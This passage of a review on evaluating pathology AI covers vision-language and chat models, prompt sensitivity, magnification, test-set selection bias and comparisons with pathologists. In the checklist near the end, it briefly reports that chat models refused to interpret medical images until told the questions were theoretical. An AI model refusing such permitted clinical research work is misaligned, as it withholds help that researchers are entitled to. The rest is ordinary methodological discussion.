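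The breast, lung and kidney tests contained only the cancer types named in the prompts, with no benign slides. A score of 91% therefore means that CONCH can usually tell ductal from lobular breast cancer once someone knows that the slide contains one of them. The tests did not measure whether CONCH can find cancer, which most of the intended uses described earlier require. Lu and colleagues did not expect zero-shot classification to be accurate enough for most clinical uses.

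### Why fine patterns are harder

Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma of the lung often look different across much of the tumour, so a few good patches are enough to separate them. The growth patterns of adenocarcinoma, however, often occur together on one slide, and the reference label is the pattern that covers the most area. Top-K pooling gives scores that depend little on area. If a slide is 80% acinar and 5% papillary, both patterns can have ten patches that match their prompts well, and the result then depends on small differences between the two prompts.

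The growth-pattern test was also small and uneven, with 59 acinar slides but only five papillary ones. CONCH's lead over PLIP could be due to chance (p = 0.055). Pathologists disagree about these patterns more than about the main subtypes, which adds errors to the labels.

Some of the 30 brain tumour classes differ by a mutation, such as anaplastic astrocytoma with and without a mutated IDH1 gene. A routine slide shows that difference indirectly at best. Even so, 37.1% is well above the 3.3% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on CONCH's image vectors did far better on the same slides, so the vectors contained information that classification with prompts did not use.

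The Gleason result looks better than the growth-pattern result partly because the Gleason test used single patches, which need no pooling. It was also scored with weighted kappa, which penalises confusion between neighbouring patterns only lightly.

### What newer models reach

CONCH's 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest. KEEP and MUSK are newer contrastive models for pathology, and in *ALICE*, Li, Guan and colleagues (July 2026) added a model that learned by imitating eight others, including CONCH, KEEP, MUSK and TITAN. They tested four of these models on six slide-level tasks. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy with K fixed at 5.

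| Task (number of classes) | CONCH | MUSK | KEEP | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer subtypes (2) | 83.3% | 87.0% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Lymph node metastasis (2) | 52.8% | 64.2% | 66.3% | 78.3% |
| Rare childhood tumours (4) | 57.0% | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Ovarian cancer subtypes (5) | 56.9% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| Brain tumour families (9) | 34.8% | 44.6% | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| Origin of bone metastases (10) | 42.8% | 23.0% | 41.0% | 48.8% |

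CONCH scored 83.3% on lung subtypes here, compared with 90.7% in the test by its developers, Lu and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the slides came from different collections and Lu and colleagues reported their score for the best of five values of K. The 83.3% is the better guide to what a laboratory would get on new slides with K fixed in advance. ALICE's scores also come from its developers and need the same independent check.

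The progress is smaller on single patches. Across 12 patch-level tasks, average balanced accuracy was 54.0% for CONCH, 55.7% for MUSK, 56.6% for KEEP and 62.3% for ALICE. ALICE reached 91.0% on colorectal tissue types. But all four models scored between 50% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, on microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours that affects treatment.

Li and colleagues tested TITAN only on tasks without text prompts, and Cheng and colleagues left the model out of PathLang because it encodes whole slides.

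The best value of K depends on how much of the slide the disease occupies. For lymph node metastasis, ALICE's score fell from 81.8% with K = 1 to 69.7% with K = 50. A metastasis may fill only a few patches, so a larger K mixes normal tissue into the tumour score. For brain tumour families, KEEP's score rose from 43.9% to 59.6% over the same range, probably because the tumour filled many patches and averaging them reduced the effect of outliers. A laboratory can use this reasoning to choose K before it sees any results.

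Even 81.8% is close to the 80% for the model in the earlier example of 10,000 slides, and that model missed far too many cancers to be used to rule slides out.

### How wording changes the score

In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025) built Histo-VL, a benchmark of more than five million patches from 26 organs. It covers seven kinds of task, from detecting cancer to identifying tissue types. They tested seven models and found that CONCH did best on all their measures combined, although other models led on some tasks. The models' confidence was badly calibrated.

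To isolate the effect of wording, they tested ten captions on the same colorectal tissue images. Four appear below, with "adipose tissue" marking where each class name goes.

| Caption | CONCH | PLIP | QuiltNet | BiomedCLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photomicrograph showing adipose tissue" | 66.5% | 59.8% | 46.6% | 50.6% | 19.1% |
| "a histopathological photograph of adipose tissue" | 42.0% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 53.4% | 23.4% |
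| "presence of adipose tissue" | 39.8% | 50.8% | 47.7% | 34.3% | 15.8% |
| "a colorectal photomicrograph showing adipose tissue" | 48.2% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 19.3% |

CONCH scored highest with the first caption but lower than PLIP, QuiltNet and BiomedCLIP with the second. A comparison that used only one of these captions would have given a misleading ranking. QuiltNet's scores varied least, with a range of 7 points over all ten captions, but never exceeded 52%.

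Averaging many phrases is the usual remedy, and Lu and colleagues found that it generally beat a typical single prompt, except when a model's accuracy was close to chance. But when Al Majzoub and colleagues combined four names per class with 22 templates, CONCH's accuracy fell by almost 30% on tissue types and rose by 38% on detecting immune cells within tumours.

In *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design*, Sharma, Alagha and colleagues (2025) used 3,507 digestive-system slides from routine care at a Montreal hospital, 814 of them with invasive cancer. They tried nine prompts on CONCH, Quilt-Net (also written QuiltNet) and Quilt-LLaVA, a chat model built on Quilt-Net. CONCH's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.876, ranging from 0.736 with the worst prompt to 0.935 with the best. Quilt-LLaVA averaged 0.753 and Quilt-Net 0.666.

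The worst prompt for CONCH and Quilt-Net began by telling the model that it was an expert pathologist. This is common in prompts for chat models, but a contrastive model does not follow instructions, so the extra words only move the text vector away from the vectors of the captions the model was trained on.

Naming the exact tissue helped all three models in the Montreal study, but adding "colorectal" to the first Histo-VL caption lowered CONCH's score by 18 points. The choice between near-synonyms also mattered. For precancerous change, "dysplasia" worked best for Quilt-Net, "atypia" for Quilt-LLaVA and "precancerous" for CONCH. These results don't support any general rule for writing a good prompt.

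CONCH's results also varied by tissue, with an average area of 0.97 at the gastroduodenal junction, 0.84 in lymph nodes and 0.52 in the appendix. The appendix figure is based on only four invasive slides. Before using even the best of these prompts, a laboratory would still need labelled slides to choose a good cut-off.

### PathLang's test of equivalent diagnoses

PathLang (Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) reworded the diagnosis itself, whereas most earlier tests changed the sentence around it. Six pathologists had checked the alternative wordings, which included "metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node" and "nodal metastatic carcinoma". The study tested nine contrastive models on five public slide collections. The accuracies below are for two collections of lymph node slides. The task is to detect metastasis in CAMELYON16 and to choose one of four stages in CAMELYON17.

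| Collection and model | Short prompt | Medium | Long | Clinical report style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16, CONCH | 59.8% | 40.5% | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| CAMELYON16, KEEP | 65.6% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| CAMELYON17, CONCH | 11.8% | 17.2% | 67.3% | 45.5% |
| CAMELYON17, KEEP | 16.4% | 63.5% | 23.9% | 7.6% |

These are plain accuracies, which make the models look better than they are. About 40% of the CAMELYON16 slides contain metastases, so labelling every slide positive would give an accuracy of about 40%, and labelling every slide negative would give about 60%. Many of the results in PathLang are close to one of those two values. With the standard prompt, QuiltNet had an accuracy of 40.2% and an F1, averaged equally over the two classes, of 0.287, which are the scores a model would get by labelling every slide positive.

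A new phrase can reverse many answers because a slide's similarities to the two classes differ so little. On CAMELYON16, KEEP's similarity to the right class exceeded its similarity to the wrong one by only 0.0065 on average. Rewording the phrase for one class changes its similarity to every slide, so a shift of 0.01 can move a large part of the test set from one class to the other. Across five equivalent wordings, KEEP gave the same answer for 78% of the CAMELYON16 slides, while BiomedCLIP and QuiltNet did so for none.

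With the standard prompts, the highest area under the ROC curve on CAMELYON16 was 0.624, for MUSK, so changing the cut-off would not have made them perform well. That area is much lower than CONCH's average of 0.84 on the Montreal lymph nodes, but the slides, prompts and magnification all differed, so we can't tell which of them caused the gap.

Averaging prompts helped some models and harmed others. On CAMELYON17, averaging all nine wordings raised MUSK's accuracy from 27% for a random single prompt to 60%, but lowered PathGen-CLIP's from 30% to 8%. Cheng and colleagues chose the wordings to cover different styles, not to match how often pathologists use each one, so the results show how far scores can move but not how often they would move that far in practice. Scores were also unstable with mean pooling, so patch selection cannot be the only cause.

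### How magnification changes the score

Magnification determines how much tissue a patch covers and how much detail it shows. At ×5, a patch of 256 by 256 pixels is about half a millimetre wide, but a nucleus 8 microns wide spans only four pixels. At ×40, the same nucleus spans 32 pixels, but the patch is 64 microns wide and contains little of the surrounding tissue. Grading often depends on seeing nuclei in detail, while recognising a gland or the edge of a tumour depends on the wider view.

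In *Multi-Resolution Pathology-Language Pre-training Model with Text-Guided Visual Representation*, Albastaki, Sohail and colleagues compared PLIP, QuiltNet, BiomedCLIP and MI-Zero at four magnifications. They report that the models performed best at ×20 in 13 of 14 trials, while ×5 and ×40 usually ranked third or last. Before testing, they trained each model further on patches at the magnification being tested, so the result may not hold for the models as released.

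Tests without that extra training gave mixed results. Al Majzoub and colleagues found that most models graded breast cancer best at ×10 and ×40, and that accuracy on breast tumour subtypes fell as magnification rose from ×40 to ×400. The subtype figures include the eyepiece's magnification, so ×400 there corresponds to about ×40 on a slide scanner. Sharma and colleagues found that higher magnification generally helped but made almost no difference to CONCH.

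A sensible default is the magnification that the developers used for slides, which was ×10 for CONCH. The laboratory should also keep the patch size the same, because most programs resize every patch before encoding it. Shrinking a 512-pixel patch at ×20 to 256 pixels, for example, leaves the same detail as at ×10.

Stain processing needs the same care. Al Majzoub and colleagues tested models on colorectal image patches with and without software that standardises the patches' colours. Without it, accuracy fell by anywhere from 2% for BiomedCLIP to 12% for one version of MI-Zero.

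### Why choosing prompts on test cases is a form of training

Scores vary a lot with a prompt's wording, but trying many prompts on the labelled slides and reporting the best score overstates accuracy. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 prompts on 100 slides each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance gives each score a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 89% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Real prompts share many of their errors because they run on the same slides, which usually reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

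Some prompts work better than others, and choosing one by its score on labelled slides is a form of adaptation. As the comparison with a linear probe showed, the class vectors are the weights of a contrastive model's classifier. Picking one of 50 prompts therefore means picking one of 50 sets of weights, which is a cruder version of the search done in training. This is acceptable if the laboratory reports it and tests the chosen prompt on other slides.

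The same applies to every other setting. Ten prompts, five values of K and four magnifications make 200 combinations. Cheng and colleagues chose the pooling rule for each model and collection by its accuracy on the test labels, and they warn that this inflates their main results. In the Montreal study, CONCH's best result from nine prompts tested on the same slides was 0.935. A laboratory that picked one of those prompts at random would have got 0.876 on average.

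To avoid choosing settings on the same slides used to score the model, the laboratory can fix every setting in advance. Alternatively, it can divide its labelled slides by patient, choose the settings on one part and score the model once on the other. The second approach usually gives a better model, but the report should then state how many labelled slides were used to choose the settings, because the result is no longer zero-shot.

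The laboratory should also test the wording that will be used in practice. If the software always uses the same prompts, only those need testing. If pathologists will type their own, the laboratory should test a range of wordings they would plausibly use and give the worst score as much weight as the average.

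## Testing chat models and comparing them with pathologists

A chat model receives only part of a slide. Its accuracy can more than double depending on which parts it receives, at what magnification, and whether it receives them all at once. A laboratory should therefore make these choices before it compares a chat model with a specialised system or with its own pathologists.

### How the slide is presented

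Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, tested 72 ways of showing a slide to GPT-5. They varied the magnification (×5, ×10 or ×20), the patch size (224, 512, 896 or 1,024 pixels across) and the number of randomly chosen patches (10, 20 or 30). They also varied whether GPT-5 saw all the patches in a single request or answered separately for each one, with the most common answer taken as final. They tried all 72 combinations on 100 slides, then ran the 36 single-request combinations on all 934 questions in the MultiPathQA benchmark.

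Earlier studies had usually given general-purpose models small, highly magnified patches and taken a vote across the answers. GPT-5 identified the cancer type with a balanced accuracy of 15.1% and the organ with 38.1% when given 30 patches of 224 pixels at ×20. Its balanced accuracy was 39.5% for cancer type and 62.9% for organ when it was given 20 patches of 896 pixels at ×10 in a single request.

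Both changes raised the scores. Putting the same small patches into one request brought them to 23.8% and 43.8%, and using larger, less magnified patches produced the rest of the gain. A vote gives a patch of ordinary connective tissue as much weight as a patch of tumour, and the model is never shown two areas side by side. The small patches also show very little tissue. Each is about 0.11 millimetres wide, compared with 0.9 millimetres for the larger ones, so 20 large patches cover about 43 times as much tissue as 30 small ones.

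| Task in MultiPathQA | GPT-5, small patches, vote | GPT-5, same patches, one request | GPT-5, best settings for the task | Best pathology-specific system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer type | 15.1% | 23.8% | 43.9% | PathAgent, 9.3% |
| Organ | 38.1% | 43.8% | 71.6% | PathAgent, 38.9% |
| Prostate cancer grade | 21.5% | 27.2% | 31.0% | MedGemma 1.5, 19.6% |
| SlideBench questions | 49.0% | 51.1% | 61.9% | SlideChat, 70.5% |
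| Questions written by pathologists | 39.1% | 51.6% | 63.3% | PathAgent, 44.5% |

The first three rows give balanced accuracy and the last two give plain accuracy. The "best settings" results are inflated because Weihrauch and colleagues picked those settings on the same questions they used for scoring. Picking prompts on test slides inflates results in the same way.

For a cleaner check, they took 185 slides covering 12 cancer types from a collection they had not used before. They compared small patches with the larger ones at ×10, always in a single request. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 55.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.5% to 39.7% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. For GPT-5 it rose only from 32.7% to 36.5%, which could be due to chance. Larger patches in one request are a sensible starting point, but the benefit depends on the model, so a laboratory should measure it on its own slides.

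### Why grading favoured higher magnification

GPT-5 identified the organ and the type of cancer best from large patches at low magnification. Both are often visible in how the tissue is arranged. For prostate cancer grading, the model did best with 512-pixel patches at ×10 to ×20 magnification. Weihrauch and colleagues think grading depends on fine cellular detail, which low magnification hides.

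The size of the specimen may also matter. A prostate biopsy is a thin strip of tissue, and for about a third of the combinations of prostate slide, patch size and magnification, there was too little tissue to fill 30 patches. When the patches already cover most of the tissue, widening the view adds little information and still reduces detail.

GPT-5 did not grade well at any setting. Patch size, magnification and number of patches explained 88% of the variation in its organ scores but only 20% of the variation in its grading scores, so presenting the images better is unlikely to fix its grading.

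### What this means for earlier comparisons

Developers of pathology systems often use a general-purpose model as the baseline. If that baseline is given only a thumbnail, or its answer is a vote over tiny patches, part of the new system's lead comes from how the slides were presented to the baseline. GPT-5 was slightly behind PathAgent at identifying organs with the old settings, but more than 30 percentage points ahead with the best settings. *SlideBank* has the same weakness because it gave each general-purpose model one thumbnail.

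Specialised training may still be useful despite this result. SlideChat, a pathology-trained chat model that accepts whole slides, kept its lead on SlideBench. Weihrauch and colleagues also tuned the input for GPT-5 but took the specialised systems' scores from an earlier paper, so those systems had no equivalent tuning. Even at 43.9%, GPT-5 got the cancer type wrong more often than right.

### DALPHIN's comparison with 31 pathologists

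In *DALPHIN*, Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) gave chat models and pathologists the same images and questions. They collected 300 cases from six institutions in six countries, covering 130 diagnoses in 14 branches of pathology. The pathologist who contributed each case selected regions at useful magnifications, and the team added a low-resolution overview of the slide.

The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+, a successor to PathChat. The team ran the two general-purpose models in September 2025, while PathChat+'s developers ran their own model. The 31 human readers (24 certified pathologists and seven in training) answered questions on 115 of the cases. One expert with more than ten years in the relevant branch of pathology and three non-experts read each case. The pathologist who contributed the case provided the reference answers and had access to the whole slide, the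 patient's history and any other test results.

| Task | Score | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PathChat+ | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the organ or normal tissue | Points for exact and near matches, from 0 to 1 | 0.438 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.948 | 0.782 |
| Say whether there is a neoplasm (a tumour, benign or malignant) | F1 | 0.809 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.928 |
| Call the tumour benign, uncertain, in situ or malignant | Cohen's kappa | 0.377 | 0.620 | 0.708 | 0.775 | 0.645 |
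| Name the diagnosis | Text similarity | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question about the case | Accuracy | 78.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 84.3% | 75.5% |
| Answer an open question about the case | Text similarity | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

All three models did much worse than the experts on questions about the organ or normal tissue. Soft tissue was the hardest area, and PathChat+ often answered that no normal tissue was visible.

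**Neoplasm.** The F1 scores make the models look more alike than they are. Of the 115 cases, 79 had a neoplasm, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.814, slightly above GPT-5's score. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. Gemini found 98.7% of the neoplasms but recognised only 50.0% of the cases without one. GPT-5 found 72.2% of the neoplasms and recognised 86.1% of the cases without one. PathChat+ matched Gemini's sensitivity with a specificity of 77.8%, while the experts had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 91.7%.

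**Tumour behaviour.** PathChat+ scored between the experts and the non-experts, Gemini slightly below the non-experts, and GPT-5 far below both groups.

**Diagnosis.** PathChat+ did significantly better than the non-experts, but its performance differed between common and rare cancers. On 19 common cancers its similarity score was 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the experts. On 33 rare cancers it scored 0.88 and the experts scored 0.96. These groups are small, and Lems and colleagues treat them as exploratory, but PathChat+'s average score is still not a reliable guide for a laboratory that mainly wants help with rare tumours.

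In the multiple-choice test on all 300 cases, the three models scored between 74.3% and 77.7%, with no significant difference between them. PathChat+ had an advantage in naming the diagnosis, but not in this format.

On the open question, the similarity scores in the table hardly differ. On other text measures, Gemini did better than both rivals across the full set of cases, partly because its answers were shorter.

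### Why "no significant difference" does not establish equivalence

The difference between PathChat+ and the experts was not statistically significant on four of the six tasks (neoplasm, tumour behaviour, diagnosis and multiple choice). The same was true of Gemini on tumour behaviour and the open question, and of GPT-5 only on multiple choice. The test does not show that PathChat+ is as good as an expert on those four tasks.

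A significance test checks whether the observed difference is too large for chance to explain easily. With few cases, chance can explain quite large differences. PathChat+ was 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the experts on the multiple-choice questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly −2 to 18 points. An interval that accounted for the model and the experts answering the same questions would probably be somewhat narrower. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, but also with a gap that would matter to patients.

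The lack of a significant difference does not prove equivalence. On the neoplasm task, PathChat+ did not differ significantly from either the experts or the non-experts, so by that reasoning it would be equivalent to both groups.

To show equivalence, a laboratory has to decide in advance how large a deficit it would accept, then test enough cases to rule out anything larger. If the model and the experts both have a true accuracy a and make independent errors, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a deficit of d is about:

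n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2a(1 − a) / d²

If accuracy is 80% and the acceptable deficit is 5 percentage points, the comparison needs about 1,000 cases, nearly nine times the 115 that the pathologists read. It would need fewer if the model and the pathologists tended to make errors on the same cases.

Lems and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences they found significant could be due to chance. The expert scores are also uncertain, because only one expert read each case.

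### How many malignant tumours the models called benign

The most worrying errors for patients are malignant tumours called benign. GPT-5 made this error on 33.5% of malignant tumours, Gemini on 8.9% and PathChat+ on 10.8%. The table converts these shares, and the shares of benign tumours called malignant, to rates per 1,000, then applies them to a hypothetical group of 1,000 tumours, 100 of them malignant.

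| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PathChat+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours called benign, per 1,000 malignant | 335 | 89 | 108 |
| Benign tumours called malignant, per 1,000 benign | 107 | 196 | 161 |
| Invented group: malignant called benign | 34 | 9 | 11 |
| Invented group: benign called malignant | 96 | 176 | 145 |

None of these models could safely rule out cancer. Even Gemini would misclassify about one in 11 malignant tumours as benign and almost one in five benign tumours as malignant. GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms than Gemini but missed far more cancers. Which kind of error does less harm depends on the intended use.

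The gap between Gemini and PathChat+ is too small to rank them. The percentages correspond to 14 and 17 errors among 158 malignant tumours.

The models and the pathologists also made different kinds of errors. When pathologists were wrong, they more often chose "in situ" or "uncertain", labels that would usually prompt further tests or a second opinion. The models more often called malignant cases benign or benign cases malignant. PathChat+ never used either intermediate label.

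### What DALPHIN leaves out

DALPHIN is easier than daily pathology work. A pathologist had already found the important regions, so it does not test whether a model can search a slide. The contributors also chose only cases with characteristic features that allow a diagnosis from routine stains.

Other choices make the test harder. The models and readers were told the type of tissue but no other standard clinical information, such as the patient's age or history, and they could not order special stains. Pathologists normally have both, so the experts' scores underestimate their performance in practice. A chat model might also do better with the patient's history, but it could then rely on the history instead of the image.

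DALPHIN includes almost no difficult borderline diagnoses. Only three tumours were in situ and seven were of uncertain behaviour, and PathChat+ classified none of the ten correctly. Pathologists disagree most about borderline lesions, as the studies of breast and skin biopsies showed, so laboratories might most want help with these cases. Ten cases provide little evidence about whether a model would help.

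The text-similarity scores are another weakness. Those in the table above compare vectors that a language model called BioBERT produced for each answer and its reference. A similarity of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of the diagnoses were right. "Ductal carcinoma in situ" and "invasive ductal carcinoma" have similar wording but can lead to different treatment. The scores also depend on style. PathChat+ wrote longer answers to the open questions, which lowered one of the scores on which it fell behind the experts. Lems and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can miss clinically important distinctions.

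### PathoArgus tests whole slides

Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *PathoArgus*, tested 20 general-purpose, medical and pathology-specific systems on questions about whole slides and groups of slides. The test has 4,281 four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%. The slides come from the TCGA archive, and the answers come mainly from the patients' pathology reports. GPT-5.6 and most other models received a 1,024-pixel overview, 16 views at ×5 and 16 at ×20.

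GPT-5.6 had the highest overall accuracy, 57.1%. The best existing pathology-specific system, WSI-LLaVA, scored 30.5%. Liu and colleagues' own system, which selects 512 patches based on the question and each patch's position on the slide, scored 50.4%.

| Task | What the model must do | Questions | GPT-5.6 | Best existing pathology-specific system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global recognition | Identify the organ and tumour type | 804 | 85.2% | 56.6% |
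| Morphologic analysis | Grade the tumour from its appearance | 429 | 46.9% | 25.2% |
| Fine-grained recognition | Say whether the tumour has invaded nerves or small vessels | 149 | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Regional reasoning | Assess features such as local spread, surgical margins and lymph nodes | 820 | 42.9% | 26.8% |
| Cross-slide integration | Combine findings from several slides of one case | 147 | 46.3% | 34.7% |
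| Evidence-set grounding | Find which of three sets of slides contains the relevant case, or say that none does | 1,932 | 57.0% | 26.1% |

GPT-5.6's overall score depends heavily on the last task, which supplies 45% of the questions. Giving each task equal weight would lower its score to 50.4%.

GPT-5.6 did no better than guessing on nerve and vessel invasion. The invaded area can be tiny, so the 33 images may not have included it. The best score by any model was 37.6%, but a model given only text scored 30.9%, so even the best score is weak evidence that the model detected invasion in the images.

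The slides may not show the answers to some questions. A pathology report covers all the tissue from an operation, but the test has 1,099 slides for 977 cases, little more than one each. If the report mentions vessel invasion that appeared only on another slide, a model that correctly reports none on its slide will be marked wrong. The low scores may therefore reflect missing slides as well as the models' errors.

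The last task asks each question four times in the same words, with the relevant slides in the first, second or third set, or not shown at all. GPT-5.6 answered all four versions correctly for only 19 of 483 questions (3.9%). If its results on the four versions had been independent, it would have done so for about 51. It seems to have handled some versions much worse than others, so a good average on single questions does not show that its answers depend on the slides.

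### Why DALPHIN and PathoArgus rank general-purpose models differently

In DALPHIN, the pathology-trained model, PathChat+, did best on several tasks. In PathoArgus, a general-purpose model far outperformed every pathology-specific system it was compared with. Both results can be true because the studies compared different models. DALPHIN tested GPT-5 in 2025, while PathoArgus tested the later GPT-5.6 and did not include PathChat+. Neither study shows whether GPT-5.6 is better than PathChat+.

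Most of the pathology-specific systems in PathoArgus were also small open models with about 7 billion parameters, and some of these struggle to follow instructions. *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Patho-R1 and Quilt-LLaVA, on questions with four options, and they scored 20.2% and 7.0%. Guessing would give 25%, so Quilt-LLaVA's score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Beating such models is weak evidence about the value of pathology training in general.

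The form of the task also matters. DALPHIN gave the models regions that a pathologist had selected, which suits a model trained to discuss such regions. PathoArgus gave the models a sample of the whole slide and asked them to combine many views. It also used only multiple-choice questions, a format in which PathChat+ lost its advantage in DALPHIN. A laboratory should therefore give most weight to the study whose images and questions are closest to its intended use.

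### Reading a region and finding it

Liao and colleagues tested these two skills separately. Ten pathologists marked important regions on 1,822 slides at three magnifications and described what each region showed.

In the reading test, the model was given an image of a region and chose the matching description from four descriptions of the same organ at the same magnification. Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 52.2%, compared with 93.6% for pathologists on a subset of the questions. In the reverse task, matching a description to one of four images, Gemini scored 67.7%, GPT-5.2 61.0% and the pathologists 92.3%.

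The gap was much smaller when the models received the pathologists' written findings instead of images. Gemini chose the right conclusion 91.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 89.2%, compared with 96.6% for pathologists. The models could usually interpret the findings but often failed to identify them in the images. A test that describes the slide in words would therefore greatly overstate how well a model can interpret the slide itself.

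Finding a region from a description was even harder. The model could zoom around the slide before marking the matching area with a box. The score was the overlap between the model's box and the pathologist's, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. No model averaged above 0.09 at any magnification. If the boxes are the same size, a score of 0.09 means that only about a sixth of the model's box overlaps the pathologist's. At the two higher magnifications, always choosing the centre of the search area scored 0.25 and 0.28. Doubling the number of regions that GPT-5.2 could inspect made its results worse. This part of the test used only 150 queries per model, so small differences between models mean little.

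In another test, software did most of the planning. It divided 190 breast cancer slides into tiles, and the model only rated how suspicious each tile looked. The software then kept the most suspicious tiles, zoomed in and repeated the process. With Gemini, the search reached 52.2% of the tumour tiles at ×2.5, 18.5% at ×10 and 2.0% at ×40.

Most of the fall to 2.0% comes from the limit on how many tiles the software could keep. On a subset of 45 slides, a search with perfect ratings reached only 3.0% of the tumour tiles at ×40, compared with 2.2% for Gemini and 0.9% for random choice. A low percentage is also not necessarily a failure, because a pathologist does not need to see every part of a tumour at high magnification. The results suggest that Gemini rated tiles much better than chance but could not reliably locate a described finding by itself.

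### Agents that choose where to zoom

*PathNavigate* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs no training on the task. It first scans the slide at low magnification to find tissue that is unusual for that slide. During the scan, a small network learns to reproduce the features of each tile, and a tile counts as unusual if it would change the network a lot. PLIP then ranks the unusual regions by how well they match the question. A pathology chat model describes the top-ranked regions at high magnification, and a language model uses the descriptions to answer the question.

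The order of these steps matters because a question often does not name the feature that would answer it. For example, a tumour's grade can depend on one small area of abnormal nuclei that a question about grade would not mention. An agent that searches only for tissue that matches the question could miss that area.

| Agent | Test | Score with the agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathNavigate | WSI-VQA | 56.3% | 49.5% with random regions |
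| PathNavigate | SlideBench-BCNB | 59.4% | 55.7% for PathAgent |
| GIANT, using GPT-5 | Cancer type in MultiPathQA | 32.3% | 15.5% with a vote over small patches |
| GIANT, using GPT-5 | Organ in MultiPathQA | 54.1% | 42.3% with a vote over small patches |
| PathNavigate's search, using Qwen3-VL | PathoArgus | 25.9% | 26.5% for Qwen3-VL alone |
| PathAgent's search, using Qwen3-VL | PathoArgus | 25.5% | 26.5% for Qwen3-VL alone |

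The first row isolates the effect of navigation best, because only the choice of regions changes. Navigation appears to add about 7 percentage points there. PathNavigate's score also benefits from summaries of similar cases, which it takes from an archive and adds to the prompt. Without the archive, it scored 53.8% on WSI-VQA. If the summaries contain diagnoses, they act as examples and the result is not strictly zero-shot.

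GIANT more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy on cancer type compared with the weak presentation described earlier. When Weihrauch and colleagues instead showed GPT-5 20 large random patches together, without any navigation, it scored higher than GIANT on both cancer type (39.5%) and organ (62.9%). Yang and colleagues likewise gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only a thumbnail, so PathNavigate's large lead over those models does not show that an agent is better than a well-presented set of patches.

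In PathoArgus, neither search strategy improved on the plain model. All three scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have been too weak to use the right region even when the agent found it.

Agents are also slow. In Liao and colleagues' test of tile-by-tile search, GPT-5.2 took about 21 minutes per slide and Gemini 3 Flash about 47, at a cost of roughly 20 US cents. That may be acceptable overnight, but not while a pathologist waits. Before adopting an agent, a laboratory should compare it with the same chat model given random patches of a suitable size.

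### Setting up the laboratory's own test

These studies point to several choices that a laboratory should make before testing a chat model.

- **Settings:** Choose the patch size, magnification and number of patches on separate slides. Record the exact model version and how much reasoning it is set to do.
- **Conversation:** Test the model the way pathologists will use it. When Gemini and GPT-5 answered DALPHIN's questions in sequence, an early mistake could affect later answers, and both did significantly better on multiple choice when each question stood alone. PathChat+ did better in sequence.
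- **Benign and non-tumour cases:** Include them in realistic numbers. Lems and colleagues had to remind the models that a lesion might not be a tumour, because in a pilot study the models had otherwise concentrated on tumour diagnoses.
- **Refusals:** Count them as failures. The DALPHIN team told the models that each question was only theoretical, to stop them refusing to interpret medical images. In the GPT-5 input study, the online service blocked a few requests and the researchers left those cases out. A laboratory cannot leave out a patient.
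- **Scoring:** Ask pathologists to grade free-text answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They should record whether each error would change treatment, which text similarity cannot measure.

### Results for newer models

These are the general-purpose models that each study tested.

| Study | Published | General-purpose models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lems and colleagues | May 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
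| Yang and colleagues | May 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others |
| Weihrauch and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus |
| Liao and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and others |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 and others |

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which were available by December 2026. Those models may well read slides better, but their general ability is not enough to show that they do. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored more than 25 percentage points higher on difficult medical questions in text. On microscope images of breast tumours, however, GPT-5 scored 71.7% and GPT-4o 71.5%. On questions about images taken from whole slides, GPT-5 scored 69.4% and GPT-4o 68.0%. GPT-5 did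 worse on blood cells, scoring 75.2% to GPT-4o's 80.0%.

Laboratories can use DALPHIN to check a newer model. Its images and questions are public, but its reference answers are not, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in training. A laboratory can look for recent entries on the Grand Challenge website, or run the model itself and submit the answers for scoring. The result would show how the model compares with those tested in 2025, but the laboratory would still need to test the model on its own slides to see how it performs on them.

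## Measuring the gap to a fine-tuned system

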